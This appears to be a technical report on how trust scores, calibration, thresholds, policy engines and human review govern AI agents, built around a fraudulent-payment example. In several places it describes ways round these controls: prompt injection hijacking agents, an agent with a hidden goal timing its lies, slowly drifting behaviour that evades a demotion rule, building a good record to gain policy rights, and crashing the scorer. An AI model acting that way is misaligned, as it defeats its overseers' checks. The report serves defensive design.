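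One remedy is to fit a single model, such as a logistic regression, to all the signals. If two checks always agree, the fitted model doesn't count the second as extra evidence. But the training data must include labelled cases where the checks disagree, and those are scarce. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a similar adjustment for AI systems that vote on changes to computer infrastructure. It calibrates each voter's stated confidence using earlier rulings, the voter's reliability in that subject area, the completeness of the evidence and the observed correlation between voters.

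### One number for several problems

Suppose three research agents each send a bad message 3% of the time. The first misreads invoices, the second has a hidden goal and lies, and hostile web pages occasionally hijack the third. All three could have a trust score of 0.97, but that average is a poor guide to whether to trust any of them on a $40,000 payment. The first agent's errors are probably scattered across its work, while the second may wait to lie until the largest payment. The third may be safe whenever it reads only internal records.

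A weighted sum adds another difficulty. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, calculate an agent's readiness for authority as

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

where T is trust, S is the stability of the agent's behaviour, and R is the risk of the current situation. An agent with T = 0.9, S = 0.9 and R = 0.8 scores 0.56. So does an agent with T = 0.7, S = 0.8 and R = 0.15. Two new agents with these values would start at the same level of authority, although the first is a reliable agent in a dangerous situation and the second is a less reliable agent in a safe one. (Later levels also depend on how each agent's score has changed over time.)

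Nobody could calibrate this number as it stands, because no event is supposed to happen 56% of the time when g is 0.56. Shihab and colleagues state that their weights and thresholds are design values and that they did not calibrate them against data. They tested the policy only on 100 simulated histories, where changing the weights changed how long an agent took to regain authority after a problem. Their results describe how the rule behaves, as intended, but don't show that an agent with a higher score is safer.

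A-Trust avoids part of this problem by estimating six separate probabilities. A payment system could go further and estimate the chance of specific events, such as "this account number is wrong" or "this text contains an instruction to the agent". The company could then check each estimate against what happened, and respond to each kind of event differently.

### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for overconfidence. It converts a score p to log-odds z = log(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T and converts the result back:

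p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The company chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled messages and must assume that future messages will resemble them.

Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can't help a detector recognise an attack it has missed. In their tests, Lan and colleagues sent uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for a second check. With the larger Prompt Guard model as the first check, the system had to send 91.89% of all inputs to GPT-5.5 to miss no more than 1% of attacks. Temperature scaling did not change that figure.

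Temperature scaling also can't correct for a different base rate, because that requires adding a constant to the log-odds instead of dividing them. Platt scaling is slightly more flexible. It replaces z/T with az + b and fits both constants, so it can correct both faults, but it needs labelled messages in their natural proportions or a separate estimate of the base rate.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. It measures the guard model's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" by giving it a blank input. Llama Guard, for example, gives a single space a 75.5% chance of being safe. The method divides the model's probabilities for a message by those for the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A message first scored as 80% safe then scores about 56%. This assumes that the model has the same bias on real messages as on a blank input.

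That assumption often fails. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on prompts, Llama Guard's average ECE fell from 28.5% to 25.8%, but WildGuard's rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. Temperature scaling had smaller effects. It lowered WildGuard's ECE on prompts to 14.0%, but raised that of MD-Judge, the best model on responses, from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues chose each temperature using one small data set and applied it to all the others, as a company without its own labels might.

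A company can instead recalibrate the scores for each deployment, using its own messages. If 2% of the messages that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 turned out to be bad, the company can treat a score in that range as a 2% chance that the message is bad. This can correct almost any distortion, but it requires enough labeled messages in every range. Separate corrections for supplier records, emails and web pages would be more accurate in principle, but would divide the same few labels three ways. Human reviewers' decisions can supply some labels, though a reviewer who approves a payment may be wrong.

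### Thresholds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the need for calibrated probabilities. It uses a sample of messages with known labels to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, however badly scaled the scores are. To limit false flags to 1%, for example, the company could do the following:

1. Collect 999 good messages and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
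3. Flag a new message only if it scores above the 990th.

A new good message is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among the other scores, so the chance that it falls above the 990th is 10/1,000, or 1%. The same method can limit missed attacks. With n known attacks and a permitted miss rate α, the company takes the kth-lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, and flags everything at or above it. With 199 attacks and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. With fewer than 99 attacks, the method can't guarantee a miss rate of 1% except by flagging everything.

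The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the new message could have appeared anywhere in the sample without changing the probabilities. This is fairly plausible for good messages from the same tool over a short period, but much less so for attacks, because attackers can study the threshold and write messages that score below it.

Biswas's thresholds show how much the guarantee depends on exchangeability. He set them in nearly the same way, at the score that 99% of harmless prompts stayed below. On harmless documents, which were not exchangeable with those prompts, ProtectAI's false-flag rate was almost 40 times the intended 1%. Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over possible samples, and it doesn't determine what share of flags will be correct, which still depends on the base rate.

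### Planted attacks and the tuning phase

A company can create labels by planting attacks. It might change the account number in a copy of a supplier's API response and see whether the checks flag it. Because the company knows the right answer in advance, it can tell whether the checks were right to block or allow each test message. The test needs a payment tool that can't move real money, and the results should stay out of the agents' trust records.

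If the checks catch 84 of 100 planted attacks, the true detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 76% and 90%. The result applies to real attacks only if they resemble the planted ones, so the company should keep adding new types of planted attacks. The company has to estimate how often real attacks occur (the base rate) from investigated incidents, not planted attacks, and the estimate will usually be rough.

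Much of this work happens at the start of a deployment. Rose and colleagues warn of a "tuning" phase in which misconfigured rules deny requests they should approve. Administrators then adjust the criteria or weights so normal business can continue. How long this phase lasts depends on how the organisation measures progress and how many wrong denials and approvals it can tolerate for the resources involved.

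For agents, the company could begin by recording scores without acting on them. It would then see what happens after messages the score would have blocked, which it can't do once blocking starts. This is reasonable only if other controls, such as a rule that a person must confirm every new bank account, prevent serious losses in the meantime.

Tuning can also make the threshold too lenient. An employee whose invoice is stuck will complain the same day, but a false account number may go unnoticed for weeks. If administrators respond mainly to complaints, they will keep loosening the rules, and planting test attacks is one of the few ways to find out that they have gone too far. The company should repeat those tests whenever it changes a model, a tool or the agent's task.

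## Using a trust score to allow, restrict or block an action

A trust score has no effect until the policy engine assigns a response to it. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, the policy must still specify whether to allow, restrict or block a payment order that has a 1% chance of being bad.

### Possible responses

If the policy engine gives a low trust score to the research agent's report of a new bank account, it can respond in at least seven ways. A company can reverse some of these responses more easily than others.

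| Response | Effect | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The payment agent gets the report with a note that it may be false | Nothing, once the money has gone |
| Drop the message | The payment agent never sees the report | The software can deliver a stored copy later |
| Ask for a second source | The payment waits for another source to confirm the number | Everything except the delay |
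| Delay | The payment waits for a fixed time, such as three days | The payment can still go ahead, perhaps late |
| Reduce permissions | The payment agent can prepare orders but not send them | An administrator can restore the permissions |
| Block | The engine refuses this payment | The agent can submit it again, unless a deadline has passed |
| Quarantine the agent | The agent loses its tools and its contact with other agents | An administrator can reconnect it, but unfinished work may be lost |

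A warning is the weakest of these responses because the action still goes ahead. Microsoft (2026) describes a "soft block" in its Agent Governance Toolkit, free software for controlling agents, for agents that depart from their declared plan. Despite its name, a soft block lets the action proceed, but it lowers the agent's trust score and alerts somebody. A hard block denies the action, and a third setting only logs it.

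A soft block suits actions that the company can reverse. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a Microsoft blog post by mosiddi (2026), describes how the toolkit can reverse some of them automatically. If an agent drafts an email, sends it and then fails to update the customer database, the software runs a compensating action for each completed step, in reverse order. It can delete the draft, but it cannot undo what the recipient has read, so the company has to restrict or block an email or a bank transfer before the agent sends it.

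### A threshold based on two costs

Let p be the probability that an action is bad, C the cost of blocking a good action, and L the loss from allowing a bad one. Allowing the action costs pL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)C. Blocking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which gives

p > C / (C + L)

If wrongly blocking a $10,000 payment takes $20 of an employee's time, and allowing a bad one loses the full amount, the engine should block the payment when the probability that it is bad exceeds 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. It should therefore block even a payment that is 99.7% likely to be good.

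Checking a score at such low probabilities takes thousands of labelled payments. If the score is 0.1% but the true probability is 1%, the company allows payments that lose $100 each on average, when blocking each one would have cost about $20.

If bad messages are rare enough, ignoring a flag can be the right choice. The earlier check catches 84% of bad messages and flags 7% of good ones. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a flagged payment has a 1.2% chance of being bad, and blocking it is worthwhile. If only one in 10,000 is bad, that chance is 0.12%, and the company loses less on average by letting the flagged payment through.

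A cheap second source makes the decision much less sensitive to the score. Suppose a bank service that matches account numbers to names charges 50 cents per query, catches 90% of false numbers and never rejects a genuine one. Using it costs 0.50 + 0.1pL on average, so the best response to a $10,000 payment is:

- below about 0.006%: allow it
- between 0.006% and 1.9%: query the service
- above 1.9%: block it

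The threshold for blocking is now almost ten times higher, and the company needs far fewer labels to measure the score's accuracy in that range. Few scores could identify payments with a risk below 0.006%, so the company may as well query the service for every payment.

### Different thresholds for different actions

The same message can be safe enough for one action and too risky for another. The costs in this table are illustrative.

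| Action | C | L | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a failed server | $5,000 | $10,000 | 33% |
| Include a claim in a news summary | $2 | $10 | 17% |
| Change a supplier's postal address | $5 | $200 | 2.4% |
| Pay a $10,000 invoice | $20 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Pay a $40,000 invoice | $20 | $40,000 | 0.05% |

If a message has a 1% chance of being false, the research agent can use it in a summary, but the payment agent should not pay $10,000 based on it. An agent that restarts a server can act on a message with a high chance of being false, even though a bad restart is expensive, because leaving the server down is expensive too.

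An attacker can exploit thresholds that depend on the amount by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. Forty payments of $1,000 take as much money as one of $40,000, but the threshold for each is about 2% instead of 0.05%. The engine therefore also needs a limit on the total. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asks for limits on both individual and cumulative impact in its framework for agents, described below.

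The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 the same as a certain loss of $100. A company that could not survive the larger loss should set a lower threshold or forbid the action.

### False flags over a whole task

A threshold that looks acceptable for one message can stop most tasks. At a false-flag rate of 7% per message, only about 23% of clean tasks with 20 messages finish without a flag, if the flags are independent. For 95% to finish unflagged, the rate would have to be about 0.26%. In practice, flags may cluster, for instance when one supplier's unusual format triggers all of them. More tasks then finish unflagged, but that supplier gets almost no service.

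The harm from false flags depends on how the system responds to them. The average clean task has 1.4 false flags, which add 70 cents to its cost if each one leads to a 50-cent query. If the first flag ends the task, the company loses 77% of its good work.

Rules that restrict an agent after several violations accumulate errors too. As mosiddi describes it, the toolkit restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. Suppose the engine wrongly records a violation for 0.5% of good actions and calculates the violation rate over the last 100 actions. An agent that has done nothing wrong then has about a 9% chance of exceeding the limit in any one window of 100 actions.

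### How quickly authority should fall and recover

Reducing an agent's permissions requires a rule for restoring them. Shihab and colleagues studied a policy called TRAP, which turns their readiness score g into one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. The boundaries between levels are 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. At each interval, TRAP applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If g has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent drops immediately to the level that g supports, unless it is already lower.
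2. If g is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, the software counts one good observation. After three in a row, the agent rises one level.
3. Otherwise, the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

The paper compares TRAP with a symmetric rule that needs three observations in a row before it raises or lowers the agent's authority. Both ran on the same 100 simulated histories, in which the agent's condition worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. The table shows for how many of those 20 intervals the agent had more authority than its score supported.

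| Decline in the agent's condition | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

TRAP reacts to how fast the score falls and not to the score itself, so it works well when the decline is sudden and badly when it is gradual. An agent at level 3 whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.25 in seven equal steps stays at level 3, although 0.25 supports only level 1. An attacker could exploit this by changing an agent's behaviour slowly. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the score itself, but have not tested it. Their simulation contained no actual agent and measured excess authority against the score, so it cannot show how much harm either rule would prevent.

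*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes that telecom networks change a tool's trust state only one step at a time, however far its score has fallen. This prevents one bad measurement from cutting off a useful tool completely, but it may also let a hijacked tool keep some of its access for longer.

### The same condition with different authority

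Under TRAP, two agents with identical scores can have different permissions because their histories differ. An earlier study by Shihab, Mussa and Mansurova, which Shihab and colleagues summarise, measured this path dependence. They constructed histories that ended with the same trust, stability and risk, then compared the resulting levels. The highest and lowest were three levels apart in all 50 conditions. In one case, both agents had a trust of 0.68, a stability of 0.76 and a risk of 0.16, giving a g of 0.536, but one was at level 0 and the other at level 3.

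Part of that gap is temporary. If both agents stayed in this condition, TRAP's rules would raise the lower one to level 2 within six intervals. It would stay at level 2 because it needs a score of 0.55 to reach level 3. The other agent would keep level 3, even though both had the same score.

The histories were artificial, so the three-level gap may not be typical. In ordinary simulated runs, though, 46% to 69% of recurring conditions appeared at two or more levels, depending on how finely the researchers grouped the conditions.

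Path dependence can be reasonable, because an agent that caused trouble an hour ago may deserve less authority than one that didn't, even if both look healthy now. But if the trust score already includes the incident, the rule for restoring authority counts it a second time. An employee who sees only the current scores can't explain why one agent may send payments and the other may not, so the company should log each change of authority level with the event that caused it.

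### Language models as the policy engine

Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, give the policy engine's work to a group of language-model agents. Their test case is a simulated military network in which drones, sensors and command centres request access to one another's data. The system handles a request as follows:

1. The enforcement point intercepts the request and adds details of the user, device and session.
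2. The main agent consults "core" agents, which check identity, certificates and known threats. If any of them denies the request, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, it consults supporting agents about matters such as the device's condition and the access policy.
4. Each agent i returns a trust score sᵢ and its confidence cᵢ, both between 0 and 1. The system combines them as T = Σcᵢsᵢ / Σcᵢ.
5. The system allows the request if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, such as 0.70 for a less sensitive zone or 0.85 for a more sensitive one.

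Weighting by confidence can hide a warning. Suppose three agents each give a score of 1.0 with a confidence of 0.9, and a fourth suspects a problem and gives 0.2 with a confidence of 0.3. T is 2.76/3.0, or 0.92, so the request passes even the stricter threshold. The agents also report their own confidence, and Roy and colleagues do not test whether it is accurate.

The system made the right decision on 95.0% of 160 synthetic requests. It allowed three requests that it should have denied and denied five that it should have allowed. The exact error rates are uncertain because the published counts add up to 78 bad and 82 good requests, although the data set supposedly has 80 of each. A request took about 46 seconds when only the core agents ran and 134 seconds when all the agents did.

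Roy and colleagues also wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules, which made no mistakes on the 160 requests and took 0.7 milliseconds. The comparison favours rules because every bad request broke a condition that somebody had already written down. The slow agents ran an older model, Llama 3.1, without a graphics processor, and better hardware would make them faster. Roy and colleagues claim that language models have the advantage of being able to recognise new threats and adapt when someone edits the written policy. Testing the first claim would require attacks that the rules don't cover, and the data set has none.

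The test also left out prompt injection. Roy and colleagues argue that a compromised agent can block access but cannot grant it on its own. But all the agents share one model, so a text that misleads one may mislead several. The main agent is also a language model, and it has the tools that grant access.

### Two published designs

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) uses levels instead of a numerical score. Agents start at the bottom and earn more autonomy.

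| Level | What the agent may do | Conditions for promotion include |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | 2 weeks at this level |
| Junior | Recommend actions for a person to approve | 4 weeks, over 95% accuracy |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | 8 weeks, over 99% accuracy |
| Principal | Act alone within an approved domain | – |

Promotion also requires a security review, evidence of business value, no critical incidents, and approval from named people. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent.

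The waiting times are a poor measure of how much evidence the company has. An agent that acts twice a week takes only 16 actions in eight weeks, but showing with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99% requires about 300 actions without an error. The framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, although a Senior agent can already pay refunds without prior approval. The published evidence for the framework is the experience of one unnamed healthcare IT team, whose staff approved more than 95% of their agent's recommendations unchanged.

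Microsoft's toolkit scores each agent from 0 to 1,000. According to its *trust score calibration* guide, an agent needs at least 500 for ordinary tool calls, 700 for sensitive data and 900 for full access. Agents between 300 and 499 can only read, and the toolkit blocks or isolates those below 300. The score falls when an agent sends no positive signals for a while. This limits how long an old reputation lasts, but it penalises an agent that works well but runs only once a year.

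Microsoft's documents give different boundaries for the trust score. The guide uses the same values as the formal specification, *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination*, but the tutorial on advanced trust uses other values, and Microsoft's TypeScript version uses a scale from 0 to 1. The "rings" that mosiddi describes, which limit what an agent can run, have their own boundaries.

| Document | Boundaries | Status of an agent that scores 450 (or 0.45) |
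|---|---|---|
| Guide and specification | 300, 500, 700, 900 | Probationary: read-only |
| Tutorial | 200, 400, 700, 900 | Standard |
| Rings | 400, 700, 900 | Standard tool access |
| TypeScript version | 0.3, 0.6, 0.85 | Provisional |

The guide also puts new agents in the Standard tier, whereas mosiddi says they start in the lowest ring. Companies can change all these settings, but the differences suggest that the numbers are conventions rather than measurements. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) reports that the toolkit has more than 9,500 software tests and that its rule checks take under 0.1 milliseconds, which is evidence that the code works and is fast. To justify a boundary at 700, Microsoft would need to show that agents above it cause less harm than agents below it.

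*AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival design, points out that the toolkit's engine runs as a library in the same process as the agent. Malicious code in that process could change the policy or call a tool directly. A company can run the engine in a separate container, as mosiddi suggests, but it must also make sure the agent has no other route to its tools.

### Scores and fixed rules

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and an administrator can read it and test it in advance. But it covers only the conditions written into it. The ten-day hold on payments to changed accounts, for example, no longer stops a payment on the eleventh day. A score can reflect the time of the request, the size of the invoice and the source of the change, but it can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict.

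A company can combine the two by letting the score remove permissions but never add them. If R is the set of actions that the rules permit and S is the set that the score supports, the agent may take only the actions in

R ∩ S

The rules then still apply if a score is too high, while a score that is too low only stops useful work. In Microsoft's design, however, an agent with 900 points enters the top ring, where by default it can modify policies. An attacker who patiently builds a good record could therefore gain control of the rules. The Cloud Security Alliance reduces this risk by requiring people to approve each promotion.

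A company can use the toolkit without scores, since Microsoft says its policy rules work without the identity and trust components. For rare, large losses such as the $40,000 payment, a rule requiring independent confirmation of the account is better, because the company will never see enough bad payments to calibrate a score. Scores are more useful where decisions are frequent, mistakes are easy to reverse and the results are soon known.

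### When the scorer fails

If the scorer crashes, the engine can allow every action ("fail open") or refuse every action ("fail closed"). The control system in Oswal and Cadeddu's *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) fails closed, and they accept that an outage in it stops every agent that depends on it. In *AgentTrust* (2026), if the evaluator fails or a model returns a malformed answer, the result must be "review", with a confidence of at most 0.3. This avoids a wrong decision by the software, but a long outage could send every action to a person.

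When the scorer is down, it is safer to decide for each type of action whether to fail open, meaning to allow it without a score. For example, agents could continue to read files while all payments are held. Under the cost formula, failing open can seem acceptable even for payments. If one $10,000 payment in 1,000 is bad, the risk without a score is 0.1%, which is below the threshold of 0.2%. However, an attacker who can crash the scorer will send the false payment during the outage, when the usual base rate no longer applies.

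Agentic-ZTA denies a request if no core agent answers, but its published algorithm continues if only some do. In one of the paper's examples, a drone uses a copy of another drone's certificate. The certificate agent allows the request, but the identity agent denies it. If the identity agent had timed out, the request would have gone on to the supporting agents. To prevent this, the engine should require an answer from every core agent it consults.

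A scorer can also stop working without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a verifier in their own system that checked nothing for 50 days while its status showed it as ready. The status was based on the absence of errors, and the verifier produced no errors because it wasn't checking anything. A company can catch this by regularly sending a harmless test message that the scorer should flag, and raising an alarm if it doesn't.

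### Attackers who lower another agent's score

If a low trust score blocks an agent's actions, an attacker can do damage by lowering an honest agent's score. For example, a competitor could put text that resembles a prompt injection into a supplier's public records, so that a classifier flags every message the research agent sends about that supplier. The supplier's payments would then stop, even though nobody had stolen anything or hijacked an agent.

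Heavy penalties make this kind of sabotage more effective. If the beta score counts each flagged attack as 20 bad interactions, two provoked flags would lower the score of an agent with 50 good interactions from 0.98 to 0.55. The agent would then need 2,040 more good interactions to regain its old score.

Microsoft's specification forbids agents from relying directly on scores from untrusted peers, and makes the central registry's score authoritative. This prevents a rival from announcing a false score, but the rival can still provoke flags that the registry records as genuine.

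Automatic responses can make an attack more damaging. In the drone example, Agentic-ZTA revokes the certificate and isolates the suspicious sessions. Revocation is reasonable because someone has copied the certificate, but it would presumably disconnect the original drone too. An attacker could therefore take that drone offline by copying its certificate and letting the system detect the copy.

Provenance labels can help the engine identify the source of a problem. If the flagged text came from a supplier's web page, the engine can lower trust in that page and leave the research agent's record unchanged. It can also hold only the actions that depend on the page, so the agent can continue its work on other suppliers. Before quarantining an agent, the engine could require evidence that the agent itself misbehaved, such as an attempt to use a tool outside its permissions. The agent may have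 misbehaved because it was hijacked, in which case the company should stop it, remove the cause and test it again before deciding how much its record should count.

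## Sending low-trust actions to human review

When the policy engine can't decide whether to allow an action, it can hold the action until a person decides, which security teams call escalation. In the supplier case, an employee would review the new account number before the company sent any money. The protection this gives depends on what the employee can find out and how many other requests are waiting.

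### From flag to decision

For the supplier's new account number, an escalation could work like this:

1. The policy engine decides that a person must look at the change, either because its score falls in a range reserved for review or because a fixed rule covers every new bank account.
2. The enforcement point stores the exact action and holds it, along with anything that depends on it. Friday's $40,000 payment waits too, while the agents carry on with other suppliers.
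3. The request joins a queue, and an employee with authority over supplier records opens it.
4. The employee approves the change, rejects it or asks for more evidence.
5. After an approval, the enforcement point checks that the action it is about to carry out is identical to the one the employee saw.
6. The software records the decision.

An agent shouldn't decide for itself when to ask for human approval. CNAS points out that an agent creates "merely an illusion of oversight" when it takes 50 actions and presents three for approval. CNAS wants written criteria for when a person must authorise an action, and it wants developers to provide safe defaults because most users won't write their own criteria.

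Auto mode, the system in Claude Code that lets a model judge each action, stops the agent and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run. With a false-block rate of 0.4% and independent errors, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. The errors probably aren't independent, since an agent that has been wrongly blocked tends to try something similar.

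The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could change the account number just before a public holiday. The software should refuse an unanswered payment, or hold it longer and alert a second person, even though some genuine suppliers will then be paid late. For a failed server, where waiting is the greater danger, the software could restart it after a few minutes without an answer.

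The record of each review should include the action, the evidence shown to the reviewer, the reviewer's name, the time spent, the decision and the reason. It should also show how far a rejection extends. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and recommend separating the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. For example, an employee might reject one account number, or forbid all changes to the supplier's record until somebody has spoken to the supplier. Salerno, Gao and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so the software shouldn't treat 20 quick approvals as permission to stop requesting review.

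### What the reviewer needs to see

Most deployed products show the reviewer a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analysed 290 problem reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned the approval prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

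A better screen for the supplier case might contain the following (the details are invented).

| Item | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Replace the bank account in this supplier's record |
| Arguments | Old account ending 4417, new account ending 9032 |
| Source of each argument | Supplier's ID: company records. New account: supplier's API, Wednesday 10:14 |
| Reason for the flag | New account two days before a $40,000 invoice is due |
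| Effect | Friday's payment goes to the new account, and the bank may not be able to recover it |
| Independent evidence | Supplier's phone number, on file for three years |

Ordinary software can fill in every row. The sources come from provenance labels, and the effect comes from the list of unpaid invoices.

The table contains no summary by the research agent, because if hostile text has hijacked the agent, the attacker in effect writes the summary. Even an honest agent will write that the supplier has changed banks whether or not this is true, so its summary doesn't help the employee decide. CNAS likewise argues that a reviewer has to understand what the agent did, not only what it says it did. When Anthropic showed auto mode's judge the agent's explanations and the tool outputs, both of which it normally withholds, the judge got worse at handling actions that went beyond the user's wishes.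 A human reviewer could be swayed in the same way, so any summary should go at the bottom of the screen and be presented as a claim to check.

### The load on reviewers

In the earlier example, a check flags 7,077 of 100,000 messages. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes

7,077 × 2 / 60 ≈ 236 hours

or nearly six weeks of full-time work. Only 84 of the flagged messages are bad, so someone who reviews 30 an hour meets a bad one about every 2.8 hours. At $4 per review, the company spends about $337 for each bad message in the queue, even if the reviewer misses none of them.

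Lowering the false-flag rate helps far more than reviewing faster. If the check flagged 0.4% of good messages instead of 7% and still caught 84 bad ones, the queue would shrink to about 484 messages and take about 16 hours to review. Roughly one in six of those messages would be bad.

### When an imperfect reviewer is worth using

As before, blocking a good action costs $20 and allowing a harmful one costs $10,000. We also assume that a review costs $4 and that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, then on average allowing it costs 10,000p dollars, blocking it costs 20(1 − p) dollars, and sending it to review costs $4.

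Sending the action to the perfect reviewer costs less than allowing it when p is above 0.04%, and less than blocking it when p is below 80%, so almost any doubtful action would be worth reviewing.

Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer catches a share d of harmful actions and never rejects a good one, the average cost rises to

4 + 10,000(1 − d)p

which shrinks the useful range sharply.

| Harmful actions caught | Review is the cheapest choice when p is |
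|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04% to 80% |
| 90% | 0.04% to 1.6% |
| 70% | 0.06% to 0.53% |
| 50% | 0.08% to 0.32% |
| Under about 20% | Never |

If a reviewer misses 30% of bad messages, blocking is cheaper than review once p exceeds about 0.53%. The flagged messages in the queue above each have a 1.2% chance of being bad. If each one led to a $10,000 payment, sending a message to this reviewer would cost about $40 on average, and blocking it about $20. The company would spend 236 hours on reviews and still be worse off than if it had blocked every flagged message.

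This result depends on the $20 cost of a wrong block, which has to cover everything that follows, including eventually getting a genuine supplier paid. If a wrong block costs $200 because the supplier stops deliveries, the same reviewer is worth using up to about 6%.

### How carefully people review

Reviewers may catch much less than 70%. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve the nearly 99% of messages in the queue above that are harmless. Stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they object when they have something substantial to read.

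Anthropic also measured attention directly in a coding study, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

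At the costs above, a reviewer who catches 13.6% is never worth using. But the testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. The study also compared the testers with auto mode, a product Anthropic had an interest in promoting. The testers' circumstances less easily explain the decline over a session, because they stayed the same throughout. An attacker could exploit this decline by provoking dozens of harmless flags before sending the false account number.

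People do better with a few plainly described actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, spending about eight seconds on each. At these rates, a $4 review would be the cheapest choice between about 0.09% and 0.37%. The figures probably overstate how well reviewers would do in a real queue, because more than a third of the actions in the study were bad, and real reviewers might go hours without seeing one.

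People tend to stop approving each action as they gain experience with an agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when needed. That can work for code, which a user can test and revert, but an employee who interrupts after a bank transfer is too late.

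*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices skipped close review more often than the others. The survey can't show why, but it gives little support to the idea that warning developers about the danger is enough to make them review actions closely.

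Researchers described these habits long before AI agents. Wu and colleagues cite work showing that repeated warnings receive less attention over time, and that people monitor automation less closely when busy with other tasks. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Alarm fatigue, a term familiar from hospitals, is the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones. A reviewer in the queue above could approve the false account number out of automation bias, because the agent proposed it, or out of alarm fatigue, because the previous 83 flags were harmless.

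### Auto mode as the reviewer

Anthropic tries to reduce approval fatigue by asking people to approve fewer actions. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode's judge blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers.

Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so in this test a tired person added almost no protection as a backstop.

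Auto mode's own error rate depends heavily on the test. It missed 17% of the real cases described earlier. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Ambiguity is a plausible cause of the difference. A command to wipe a database looks dangerous in any context, but whether "clean up the old servers" covers a particular server depends on what the user meant.

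Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to manually review high-stakes changes that Claude makes to production infrastructure.

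### Last safeguard or formality

CNAS calls human oversight the final layer of defence when the controls on the model and the system have failed. It argues that people are, for now, much harder to manipulate than models, and recommends that human reviewers check untrusted summaries that no automatic rule can validate. Many companies also want human oversight, at least for large decisions. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) lists several respondents to NIST who want oversight to increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. One of them, Docusign, warns that an agent could renew a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

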